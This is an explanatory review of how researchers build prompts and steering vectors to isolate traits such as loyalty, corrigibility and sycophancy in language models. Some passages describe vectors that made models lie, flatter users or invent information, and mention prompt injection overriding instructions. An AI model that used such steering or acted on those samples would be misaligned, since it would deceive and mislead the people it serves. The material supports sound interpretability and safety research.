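# Prompt designs for isolating and steering behavioural traits in language models

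## From a prompt to a steering direction

Steering a language model means changing how it behaves without retraining it. The usual target is a trait, a behavioural tendency that shows across many situations, such as altruism, loyalty or risk aversion. A researcher who wants a more cautious or less flattering model can write an instruction into the prompt, the text the model receives. The researcher can also add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the numbers the network computes as it runs. Researchers usually derive the vector from prompts too, so both methods depend on finding words that bring out the trait and little else.

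Isolating a trait is hard because a prompt for loyalty, for example, can easily bring out obedience or warmth as well. Researchers have tried four designs: asking the model to judge an act, to take a perspective, to choose as a person would, and to weigh practical priorities. No study appears to test all four on the same trait, so a comparison has to draw on studies that cover one or two designs each.

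### What counts as a trait

The word "trait" comes from psychology. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) follows the usual definitions of a disposition as an underlying tendency that shapes responses in social contexts, and of traits as the dimensions along which individuals differ. One loyal answer is therefore weak evidence that a model is loyal, since the model may have reacted to the wording of the question. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) tests whether a profile stays the same across items, framings and tasks, as it would if it reflected a trait. Otherwise, the profile can change with the way the questions are asked.

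Many plausible candidates fail a test of this kind. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected records of AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, often with tools) and extracted 318 features of what the agents did and how they wrote. They kept a feature only if it was stable within a task, if differences between models carried over from one task to another, and if it told models apart. Only 79 features passed, even though the threshold for carrying over between tasks was a correlation of just 0.3. These features grouped into six factors, such as planful, talkative and energetic. The factors describe working styles, which are quite different from loyalty or altruism, so the study supports the idea that models have traits but doesn't show that they have those two.

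Asking a model to describe itself is a poor way to isolate a trait. Zhao and colleagues compared their factors with the models' answers to a standard personality questionnaire and found an average absolute correlation of 0.11. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* reports a similar gap: models agreed that one should think before acting, then often recommended impulsive actions. A useful trait prompt has to elicit the behaviour, or at least have the model process a situation in which the behaviour matters.

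### Two uses of one prompt

A user can put an instruction such as "Pretend you're an honest person" before a question. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) call this prompt steering in *Steer Like the LLM*.

The same instruction can also be used to make a steering vector. A tutorial, vgel.me's *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, pairs it with an instruction to pretend to be an untruthful person. The tutorial's code runs the model under both instructions on about 300 simple facts, cut off at many different points, and records the model's internal state each time. Comparing the two sets of records gives the vector, which can then steer the model's answers without the instruction, even on questions that don't mention honesty.

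A steering vector is attractive because a researcher can adjust its strength gradually, and because prompts are open to injection attacks, in which other text overrides the instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte mention this weakness of prompts but concede that activation steering has often done worse than plain prompting.

Prompting and steering vectors can work together. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) tested a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. The model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. A system prompt asking for the behaviour raised this to 0.79, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the corresponding probabilities were 0.63, 0.67 and 0.63,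 so the vector cancelled the prompt's small gain.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. Each token passes through a stack of layers. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) steers models including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers, and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which has 28. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers, 4,096 in the Llama model and 3,584 in the Qwen model. This list is the activation, also called the hidden state.

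*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the activation at a layer as the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including that layer. Each layer adds to this running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the last token of a prompt can reflect everything before it.

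Computing a steering vector requires choosing a layer and a token position. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reads the activation at the last token of some of its prompts, just as the model begins to answer. Panickssery and colleagues append an answer letter, A or B, and read the activation at that letter.

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and subtracting one activation from another gives an arrow from the first to the second. Steering relies on the assumption that roughly the same arrow leads from disloyal to loyal behaviour whatever the starting activation.

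### The difference in means

To find that arrow, a researcher builds contrast pairs: two prompts or two responses that should differ only in the trait. Write h⁺ for an activation from the side that shows the trait and h⁻ for one from the side that lacks it or shows its opposite. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

During generation, the model's activation h at the chosen layer becomes

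h′ = h + αv

where α sets the dose, the size of the push. A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it. The later layers then carry on from h′ as if the model had computed it in the ordinary way.

Invented activations with only two numbers make the arithmetic visible. Suppose three contrast pairs give these values:

| Pair | Loyal side, h⁺ | Disloyal side, h⁻ | Difference |
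|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (5, 3) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Mean | (4, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

The steering vector is (2, 1). If a new question produces the activation (1, 3), a dose of 1 moves it to (3, 4), a dose of 2 to (5, 5), and a dose of −1 to (−1, 2).

Suppose the first number tracks loyalty and the second tracks the warmth of the wording, though real activations rarely separate so neatly. The loyal examples were warmer on average, so the vector adds one unit of warmth for every two units of loyalty. More pairs with the same bias would not fix this, but pairs in which the loyal example is less warm than its counterpart would help. If the difference in pair 3 had been (2, −1), the warmth would have cancelled out and the vector would have been (2, 0).

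One reason to use the average difference rather than a more elaborate method is that it is the best single shift by squared error, as Im and Li (2025) prove in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. Let d be the difference h⁺ − h⁻ for one pair. The average squared distance between d and a shift v, taken over all pairs, is the sum of two parts. The first is the spread of the differences around their mean, which does not depend on v. The second is the squared distance between v and that mean, which is zero when v equals the mean.

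Im and Li also compared ways of computing the steering direction on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The model chose the corrigible answer on 90% of test questions when steered with the difference in means, 82% with the weights of a trained classifier, and 68% with the direction along which the differences vary most. However, the proof covers the fit to the contrast pairs, not whether those pairs isolate the trait.

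### How large a dose

The relative size of the change made by a dose of 1 depends on the vector's length and the layer where it is added. Raj rescales the vectors for different behaviours to a common length within each layer, so equal doses at the same layer add vectors of equal length. Equal doses at different layers are not comparable, because the typical length of an activation changes with depth. Raj therefore also reports the added vector's length as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer. For example, the invented vector (2, 1) is about 2.2 units long, so a dose of 1 adds about 45% of the typical activation length at a layer where that length is 5 units, but under 5% where it is 50.

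Steering too strongly degrades the text. The vgel.me tutorial asked a model what it would tell its boss if it was late for work because of a party the night before. With the honesty vector at −2, the model's excuse was that the sky was green that day. At −1.5, it gave a usable lie, that the party had been a work event. Panickssery and colleagues limited their steering strength after larger values made open-ended answers worse.

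The standard formula also only roughly imitates a prompt, because it adds the same vector, αv, at every steered token. Heyman and Vandeputte measured a prompt's effect on the activations at each token by feeding a model the same response twice, once after a steering prompt and once after the plain question, and subtracting one set of activations from the other. For sycophancy in a small Llama model, the effect was strong at some tokens and close to zero at others.

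### History

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result while a model continued the words "I hate you because", which made the continuation affectionate. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to reading a model's representations as well as controlling them. They elicited concepts by asking the model how much of the concept a text contained, and functions such as honesty by having the model perform them. This was an early version of the distinction between judgement and perspective prompts. Panickssery and colleagues developed contrastive activation addition, which uses hundreds of pairs instead of one. Each pair repeats a multiple-choice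 question with a different answer letter at the end. They also tested the vectors on free text. Later pipelines automated the writing of prompts, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors as differences in means that start from a plain description of a trait. Early optimism has since faded, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that results vary with the concept, the prompt template, the dataset and the layer.

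### One situation, four prompts

A witness learns that a close friend has committed a theft. Each design below starts from this situation and changes only the request.

| Design | What the prompt asks for | Example request |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement prompt | Whether an act or statement is right, acceptable or true | Is it right for the witness to report the friend? |
| Perspective prompt | An answer as a given character, role or school of thought | Answer as someone who stands by friends whatever happens. Should the witness report the friend? |
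| Person-choice prompt | What people would do, or a choice as a person in the situation | Would most people in the witness's place report the friend? |
| Priority prompt | Which of several practical goals comes first | Reporting would get the owner's money back. Silence would save the friendship and the friend's job. Which matters more here? |

All four prompts involve loyalty, but each also involves something else. The judgement prompt requires the model to approve or disapprove, so a vector built from "right" and "wrong" answers might raise the model's approval of almost anything, including acts that don't involve a friend.

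The perspective prompt differs from the plain question in two ways. It has the model role-play a character, and it makes that character loyal. Pairing the loyal character with a disloyal one puts role-play in both prompts, which should remove much of it from the difference.

The answer to the person-choice prompt may rest on the model's beliefs about people. A model can predict that most witnesses would protect a friend without having that tendency itself. In the priority prompt, the model weighs friendship against money and a job, so the activations may mainly reflect weighing trade-offs, which a question about whether to repair an old car would elicit just as well.

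Direct evidence shows that the form of the question matters. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models 1,296 short scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime, varying its seriousness and how close the witness was to the culprit. Each scenario ended in one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or whether "you" report it. When the culprit was a best friend burgling a home, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting was right, citing harm and justice, but that people do not report, citing loyalty and betrayal.

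The pattern held more widely. When asked what is right, every model favoured reporting in more than 90% of cases at the median. The models predicted that people would report much less often, and these predictions depended heavily on closeness. Answers to the "you" question were more like the judgements of right and wrong. A researcher looking for loyalty would therefore have found more of it in answers to the question about people, though it may only reflect what the models believe about people. The study compared answers and did not compute steering vectors, so it does not show which question would give the cleanest direction.

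Each of these prompts needs a second prompt to form a contrast pair. The second prompt can replace the close friend with a stranger, or the loyal character with a disloyal one. Even small unintended differences between the two prompts end up in the vector. For a vector meant to mimic psychedelic drugs, the vgel.me tutorial used the awkward opposite "sober from psychedelic drugs", because "sober" alone would have brought alcohol into the contrast.

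### Reading, changing and isolating a trait

Calling v a loyalty vector involves three separate claims: that the direction can be read from the model's activations, that adding it changes the model's behaviour, and that the change is in loyalty rather than a related trait.

Reading is the easiest to establish. An activation's score is its dot product with v, calculated by multiplying the two number by number and adding up the products. In the invented example, the loyal activations score 8, 9 and 13 and the disloyal ones 3, 5 and 7, so any cut-off between 7 and 8 separates the two groups. Zou and colleagues class this kind of evidence as correlation, and ask for experiments that stimulate or suppress the activity before anyone draws a causal conclusion.

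The direction that reads a trait best is often a poor one for steering. A good probe gives less weight to any dimension in which examples on the same side vary widely. In the invented data, that correction turns the direction from (2, 1) to (3, 2), a change of about seven degrees. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between the fully corrected one and the plain difference in means, holding the disturbance to unrelated text constant. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for reading. Much of what makes a probe accurate also seems to have little effect on the output. When *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted trained probes to directions with a strong effect on later layers, their median accuracy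 fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while the median gain in steering ranged from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma.

A probe can read a trait accurately even when the trait is barely steerable. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, trained probes for five traits of an AI agent. The probes for risk-taking and eagerness to use tools were almost equally accurate, explaining 79.5% and 79.2% of the variance. Steering with the tool-use vector made the agent use its tools more, but the risk-taking vector only made it do less, at every steering strength.

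Even a vector that works may be shifting a related trait instead of the intended one. Yap's five vectors, which also covered autonomy, persistence and deference, mostly shifted a single tendency to act independently instead of deferring to the user. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) found similar links between traits when it used further training to bring them out. Making a model spiteful changed its reasoning style far more than changing its reasoning style made it spiteful. Training changes the whole network, so this is indirect evidence about vectors.

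Overlapping vectors can still be useful, though. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.6, yet adding the "nervous" vector increased nervousness more than it changed carelessness, which also moved. A stricter control, from Xu and Sun's *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026), is to compare a vector with one built the same way for a competing target. Xu and Sun suggest that a vector controls whatever differs within its contrast pairs, regardless of its name. If so, isolating loyalty depends largely on how the friend-and-theft prompts are worded.

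## Asking the model to judge

A judgement prompt has three parts: a situation, a question about whether something in it is right or acceptable, and a fixed form for the answer. In one prompt from *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a girl laughs at another student who has forgotten her lines in a school play, and the model has to rate how wrong this is with a single number from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) instead leaves a sentence unfinished, such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", and compares the probabilities of words like "justified" and "wrong" as the next word.

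Judgement prompts are popular partly because the labels are clear. Public benchmarks contain thousands of situations with human verdicts, and people agree closely on simple cases. When Liga and colleagues asked five annotators which of two short phrases described the better option, agreement was 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Scoring is also easy because the answer is often a single token. A researcher can read that token's probability directly, without using a second language model (an evaluator model) to grade free text.

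The drawback of asking for a verdict is that it captures more than the trait. A loyalty vector built from acceptable loyal acts and unacceptable betrayals may also capture general approval, the more negative tone of the betrayals, or the answer word the model is about to produce. A judgement prompt also cannot show the gap between what models judge right and what they predict people do.

### How context changes the answer

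*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) reports the largest experiment that goes from moral choices to steering. It starts from the dilemmas in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), a survey with language models as the respondents. Each dilemma offers two actions, exactly one of which breaks a common moral rule such as "Do not kill" or "Do not break the law". The options are first-person actions, such as "I kill the leader", so these prompts are close to person-choice prompts, although Sauter and Schirmer treat the answers as moral judgements.

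They then had GPT-4o rewrite the dilemmas in up to three ways and checked the results by hand. The actions stayed the same and only the context changed, as in this dilemma about a kidnapping in which killing the gang's leader is the only way to save the hostages:

| Version | Context | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The gang holds a group of strangers | 302 |
| Consequentialist | The text adds that killing the leader could prevent deaths and further crimes | 269 |
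| Emotional | The text adds the hostages' screams and pleas for help | 138 |
| Relational | The hostages are "your family" | 178 |

The relational version comes closest to a contrast pair for loyalty. It is also the tidiest, because it swaps a few words, while the other two each add a clause of ten words or more.

To reduce the influence of wording, Sauter and Schirmer asked every question in three forms. In the A/B form the model picks a letter. In the Compare form it answers a question comparing the two actions, again with one token. In the Repeat form it writes out the action it prefers. They used both orders of the actions and sampled ten answers each time, which makes 60 answers per scenario. The measure is the change in the probability of the rule-breaking action:

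preference shift = P(rule-breaking action, with added context) − P(rule-breaking action, base version)

If a model breaks the rule in 18 of 60 answers about strangers and 24 of 60 about family, the probability rises from 0.30 to 0.40, a shift of 0.10.

In the base versions, 19 of the 22 models tended to follow the rule. Added context moved nearly all of them towards breaking it, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The consequentialist version had the largest average effect and the relational version the smallest, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to emotional and relational context. The relational shift averaged 3 points in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 11 points in two DeepSeek models with 671 billion. This is a problem for anyone looking for a loyalty direction, since steering experiments mostly use small models, where the shift was smaller.

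A model's base answers are a poor predictor of how far context will move it, since models that rarely broke rules in the base versions shifted about as much as models that often did. Indecision doesn't fully explain the shifts, because GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were seldom near 50–50 in the base versions and still often reversed their choice. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in two models changed most shifts by no more than 1.5 points. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not add morally irrelevant details as a control, so some of the consequentialist and emotional shift might come from any extra sentence in favour of acting.

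The researchers also gave 20 of the scenarios to 132 people, each of whom saw one version of each scenario. Relational context shifted people's answers by 12 points, emotional context by 11 and consequentialist context by 8. These shifts were in the same direction as the models' but ranked differently by size. The researchers told participants to follow their gut feeling, which may have led them to give more weight to family and suffering than to explicit benefits.

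Models whose base answers matched people's did not necessarily shift in the same scenarios as people. GPT-4o mini matched people most often on the base versions, at 65%, while OpenHermes, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, matched on only 35%. Yet the size of OpenHermes's shifts followed people's more closely for consequentialist and emotional context, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.61, compared with 0.40 and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. With only 20 scenarios, correlations below about 0.45 could easily arise by chance, so the ranking of models is uncertain. Still, testing a model's plain verdicts is a poor substitute for testing how much family ties affect them.

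### A vector weighted by behaviour

To steer this sensitivity, Sauter and Schirmer paired each base scenario with its rewritten version and recorded the activation at the last token of both prompts in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For scenario i, call the difference between the two activations uᵢ. The usual difference in means counts every uᵢ equally. Sauter and Schirmer instead weighted each one by how much the added context changed the model's answer:

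wᵢ = max(0, P(rule-breaking action, with context) − P(rule-breaking action, base))

v = Σ wᵢuᵢ / Σ wᵢ

If the context changes the probability from 0.2 to 0.5 in one scenario, from 0.4 to 0.5 in a second and from 0.6 to 0.5 in a third, the weights are 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The vector is therefore three quarters u₁ and one quarter u₂.

The weighting removes scenarios in which the model processed the extra words but didn't act on them, and the weighted vectors steered better than unweighted ones in every comparison. But the weighting also makes it harder to isolate a trait. The formula selects for rule-breaking, so the vector can include whatever usually accompanies a rule-breaking answer. It also discards any scenario in which thinking of family made the model more careful, though that care could also express loyalty.

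For each kind of context, they built a vector from 106 scenarios and tested it on the same 32 held-out scenarios, at strengths from −5 to 5. After adding the vector, they rescaled the activation to its original length. Steering at every token worked much better than steering only at the last one. They chose layers mainly by how accurately a probe could tell base scenarios from rewritten ones. For the consequentialist vector, however, the probe was most accurate at a deep layer where steering had little effect, so they chose a different layer.

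The shift grew steadily with the dose. The last two columns below follow from the straight lines that Sauter and Schirmer fitted to their results:

| Context | Shift at dose 0 | Change per unit of dose | Shift at dose −5 | Shift at dose 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 0.089 | 0.022 | −0.021 | 0.199 |
| Emotional | 0.024 | 0.026 | −0.106 | 0.154 |
| Relational | 0.058 | 0.017 | −0.027 | 0.143 |

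The vectors also compared well with system prompts that told the model to emphasise or ignore the context. At a dose of 5, the vectors amplified all three kinds of sensitivity more than the prompts did. At −5, they reduced emotional and relational sensitivity more than the prompt did, but reduced consequentialist sensitivity less.

The vectors change the answers, but it is less clear what they control. If the relational vector carried only the influence of family ties, subtracting it should reduce the shift to zero and no further. Instead the shift goes below zero, so the steered model breaks the rule less often for family than the unsteered model does for strangers. Adding the vectors to base scenarios also made rule-breaking more likely, by 2.0 to 2.8 points per unit of dose. Sauter and Schirmer interpret this as simulating the missing context, but a general willingness to break rules would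 produce the same result. They tested each vector only on its own kind of context and on the base versions. Applying the relational vector to the consequentialist and emotional scenarios would be a good way to tell the two explanations apart.

In the side-effect tests, average scores on general benchmarks mostly fell by 1 to 3 points, but some individual scores changed more. At a dose of −5, the emotional vector cut accuracy on everyday moral judgements from 70.8% to 58.6%, while the relational vector cut it only to 69.4%. The emotional vector seems to affect moral verdicts in general, and the relational vector looks narrower, at least on this test.

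### Why the A/B form worked best

The A/B form alone gave the most effective vector, although Sauter and Schirmer had expected a vector averaged over all three question forms to be the most robust. To find out why, they measured the cosine similarity between the difference vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They compared different scenarios within the same form, and the same scenario across two forms.

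| Comparison | Consequentialist | Emotional | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within A/B | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.133 |
| Within Compare | 0.155 | 0.160 | 0.127 |
| Within Repeat | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.112 |
| A/B with Compare | 0.369 | 0.367 | 0.422 |
| A/B with Repeat | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.504 |
| Compare with Repeat | 0.201 | 0.243 | 0.311 |

The A/B form has the highest within-form similarity for every kind of context. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that it gives a more consistent signal, which the noisier forms dilute. For relational context, however, it leads Compare by only 0.133 to 0.127, so consistency can hardly be the whole explanation there. The letters may also add a label confound.

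All of the within-form similarities are low. A cosine of 0.2 means that two difference vectors are about 78 degrees apart, so most of each one is specific to its scenario. Averaging can still recover what they share. If n difference vectors all have length 1 and an average pairwise cosine of c, the squared length of their plain average is

c + (1 − c)/n

The first term comes from what the vectors have in common, and the second is leftover noise that shrinks as n grows. With c = 0.204 and n = 106, the terms are 0.204 and 0.008, so the shared part makes up about 96% of the total. For relational context it is about 94%. (The weighted average uses fewer scenarios in effect, so its noise is somewhat larger.)

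The cross-form figures are higher because they compare vectors from the same scenario. Asking about one scenario in two ways usually gives more similar vectors than asking about two scenarios in the same way, which suggests that varying the scenarios matters more than varying the question forms. However, averaging keeps everything the vectors share, including any approval that the pairs have in common.

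### The stance direction and the category direction

Liga and colleagues directly tested how much of a moral verdict is specific to morality. They wrote pairs of short phrases in which a small edit makes one version better than the other. In a moral pair, for example, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs involve norms that have little to do with morality: inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip (prudence), greeting or avoiding the host of a party (etiquette), trimming or hacking a hedge (aesthetics), and verifying or trusting a surprising statistic (evidence). The remaining pairs are purely descriptive, such as a harvest after steady rain or severe drought. Based on annotators' ratings, they kept 80 moral pairs, 107 pairs about other norms and 40 descriptive pairs.

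Fourteen Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, predicted the next word after each phrase followed by "is morally" or just "is". The score was the total probability of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable" and "good", minus that of 14 disapproving ones. The difference between the scores for the two versions of a phrase measures how strongly the model prefers the better one.

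From the activations at the last token they computed two differences in means:

stance direction = mean(acceptable versions) − mean(unacceptable versions)

category direction = mean(moral phrases) − mean(phrases about other norms)

They built the stance direction from moral pairs and pairs about other norms. For both directions, they used half of the pairs for building and the other half for testing. Adding one dose of the stance direction three quarters of the way through the network raised the scores of both versions of a pair, typically by 70% to 150% of the gap between the two scores. This happened for moral, non-moral and descriptive pairs in all 14 models.

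Suppose, as a made-up example, that comforting the child scores 0.2 and mocking the child scores −0.3, a gap of 0.5. A dose that adds 80% of the gap, or 0.4, to both scores raises them to 0.6 and 0.1. The model now approves of mocking the child, and its preference for comforting is still 0.5.

The direction is this general because the models use largely the same components for every verdict. Liga and colleagues had earlier picked out ten attention heads (the units that carry information between tokens) in each model for their effect on moral answers. These heads accounted for the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms when the prompt contained "morally", and a slightly smaller share when it didn't. Disabling them removed 23% of the gap on moral pairs and 28% on the others. The neurons that respond to a change from acceptable to unacceptable were mostly shared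 too. In the late layers, their average responses to the two kinds of pair correlated at 0.70 to 0.94. So a direction computed only from moral pairs is similar to one computed only from the other norms, with cosines of 0.72 to 0.94.

This is a problem for a vector named after a moral trait. Liga and colleagues varied loyalty, among other qualities, in their moral pairs. A "loyalty" vector built from approved loyal acts and disapproved betrayals would probably consist largely of the stance direction. It would make the model approve of loyal acts more often, so a researcher who scored only those would call it a success. But it would also make the model rate betrayals, bad manners and poor harvests more favourably.

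The category direction avoids the approval problem by comparing topics instead of verdicts. Adding it made words such as "morality" 6 to 39 points more likely when the prompt ended in "is a matter of". But when the prompt asked for an evaluation without the word "morally", adding the direction lowered the scores of every kind of phrase in every model. Liga and colleagues attribute this mostly to the negative tone of moral content in their pairs. Contrasting prompts about loyalty with prompts about a neutral subject could cause the same problem, since stories about loyalty often involve betrayal, crime or danger.

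A feature or vector found this way can also reflect the wording of the question. Liga and colleagues examined features, which are recurring patterns that a separately trained network extracts from a model's activations. Features that had seemed to separate moral from neutral prompts mostly responded to the word "morally". They were 70% to 99% as active for phrases like "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for moral phrases with the word, and almost inactive for moral phrases without it. A feature or vector found with a question about loyalty could likewise be responding to the word "loyal".

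Answering with a letter might reduce the problem. The ten shared heads mattered more than every random set of ten heads in 10 of the 14 models when the answers were evaluative words, but in only about half when the models chose between two options labelled A and B. This may partly explain why Sauter and Schirmer got their best vectors from the A/B form, though neither team tested the idea.

The models can still tell one kind of norm from another. Given five example sentences, they named the right kind for 81% to 92% of phrases. In seven of the eight smaller models, removing or exchanging a direction built from moral vocabulary weakened moral preferences by 2% to 11% and other preferences less or not at all. So these models do represent something specific to morality, but its effect on the verdict is small compared with that of general approval.

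The most useful pairs for finding it may be what Liga and colleagues call twins, which keep the scenario and change only who bears the consequence. For example, one phrase describes driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, and its twin describes leaving your own unfastened. Both acts are bad, so approval differs much less between them than between a good act and a bad one. A classifier trained on the models' activations for the main pairs picked out the moral twin about 90% of the time. A researcher studying altruism could build contrast pairs the same way, with the harm falling on someone else in one prompt and on the person acting in the other.

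The experiments used short English phrases and examined only the next word. Even the chat models received plain text instead of a conversation. The results therefore show how models complete a verdict, which may differ from how they weigh a dilemma in a longer answer.

### Separating the trait from the verdict

Another way to keep approval out of a vector is to balance it across the two sides. If the model approves of half the acts on each side, approval should largely cancel out of the difference in means. This requires some examples where the model would probably disapprove of the loyal act and approve of the disloyal one, such as a loyal friend who hides a drunk-driving accident and a disloyal one who reports it.

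*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) used this kind of balanced design for two styles of moral question. Half of the questions cited a rule and asked whether an action was acceptable, and the other half asked the model to consider the outcomes for those involved. Within each style, half of the actions were acceptable according to the benchmarks they came from. Shi trained two probes on 720 examples, one to predict the style of the question from the activations and the other to predict the verdict. In Qwen2.5-7B, the style direction correlated at 0.90 with style and 0.03 with the verdict, while the verdict direction correlated at 0.86 with the verdict and 0.02 with style. Llama and Mistral models gave similar results.

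The separation is impressive, but the style direction may mostly reflect wording. The style probe was perfect on new questions that followed the training templates. On 32 questions that Shi wrote by hand in new words, it got 19 right (59%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five, and a simple keyword list got 75%. The direction also didn't predict which style of reasoning the model used when the question didn't suggest one.

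The steering results are harder to interpret. Shi measured the logarithm of the odds that the model would answer "acceptable" rather than "unacceptable", so an increase of 2 would turn a 10% chance of "acceptable" into about 45%. The style direction moved this score about 2.3 times as far as random directions did. However, for rule-based questions about acceptable actions, Shi reports that the same dose at the same layer changed the score by +2.0 in one analysis and −1.1 in another. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so it is unclear which way the vector pushes these answers.

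Shi's main evidence that the direction does more than raise approval comes from ten scenarios in which the rule and the consequences lead to opposite verdicts. Steering raised accuracy on the rule-based questions from four out of ten to seven, and left it at eight out of ten on the consequence-based ones. A general push towards "acceptable" could also have produced this pattern. Shi argues that such a push would have changed answers in both groups, but the consequence-based scores also moved towards "acceptable", by 2.6 on average, and Shi suggests that the model was too confident in those answers for them to flip. Shi also reports that the style direction raised acceptance in all four combinations of style and verdict, despite having almost no correlation with the verdict. Balancing the examples can thus give a direction that looks independent of approval when measured, even though adding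 it still changes how much the model approves.

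## Asking the model to take a perspective

With a perspective prompt, the model can say what it would do about a friend's theft without calling anything right or wrong. This removes the most direct way for general approval to get into the vector. Researchers have used the design for single traits such as sycophancy, for occupations, and for ethical theories, including the Kantian and utilitarian vectors that Xu and Sun compared. Its drawback, as with the loyal witness, is that the activations also reflect the role-play itself.

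### The persona-vector pipeline

Most recent work of this kind follows a pipeline that Runjin Chen and colleagues developed in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. As Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) explains, the researcher supplies only the name of a trait and a description in plain language, and the rest is automatic. For loyalty, the steps would be:

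1. The researcher describes the trait, for example as standing by friends even at a personal cost.
2. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the conversation. One prompt in each pair tells the model under study to be loyal and the other tells it to be disloyal.
3. The same language model writes 20 questions that a loyal and a disloyal character would answer differently, along with a scoring guide.
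4. The model under study answers every question under every prompt, which gives 100 answers per side.
5. An evaluator model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for loyalty and for coherence. Loyal-side answers stay in if they score at least 50 for loyalty, and disloyal-side answers if they score below 50. Incoherent answers drop out.
6. The researcher averages the activations over all the tokens of each remaining answer and takes the difference in means between the two sides. This gives one vector per layer.
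7. The researcher picks a layer for steering, usually in the middle of the network or somewhat later.

The counts and thresholds come from later papers that follow the recipe. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) gives the 20 questions and five phrasings. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which builds a vector for altruism, gives the cut-off of 50 for the two sides.

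The filter in step 5 matters because models don't always follow the instruction. Suppose 30 of the 100 loyal-side answers ignore it and look just like the disloyal ones. The loyal-side average is then 0.7h⁺ + 0.3h⁻, and subtracting h⁻ leaves 0.7(h⁺ − h⁻). The direction is unchanged but the vector is 30% shorter, so random variation between answers makes up more of it. The filter restores the length, but it also makes the vector depend on how the evaluator model scores loyalty, and the evaluator may well score a theatrical display higher than a quiet one.

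Chen and colleagues tested the pipeline on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly for three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Anthropic reports that adding the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent information. When different system prompts pushed the model towards or away from a trait, the activation along that trait's vector, measured before the model began its response, predicted how it would behave.

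The researchers fine-tuned models on data that brought out the bad traits, then subtracted the vectors for those traits. This reversed the change in character but lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test. Adding the vectors during fine-tuning worked better. It reduced the training pressure to learn the traits from the data, and the models' test scores barely fell.

### How far the recipe reaches

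In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied the pipeline to 53 traits in two other models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, at doses from 0 to 2.5. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model already scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added no more than 10 points. They called it steerable if the unsteered model scored below 70 and steering added at least 10 points. In Qwen, 28 traits were steerable and 24 natural, compared with 18 steerable and 29 natural in gpt-oss-20b. The rest were intractable, meaning the recipe produced no usable effect.

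The natural traits are mostly ones that developers train assistants to show, such as empathy, trustworthiness and all nine traits of a good AI agent. The largest gains were in traits that this training discourages, including hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. If someone tries to strengthen altruism or caution in a model that already scores near the top, a good vector and a useless one will both appear to do nothing. A negative dose would be more informative, but Zeng and colleagues tested only positive doses.

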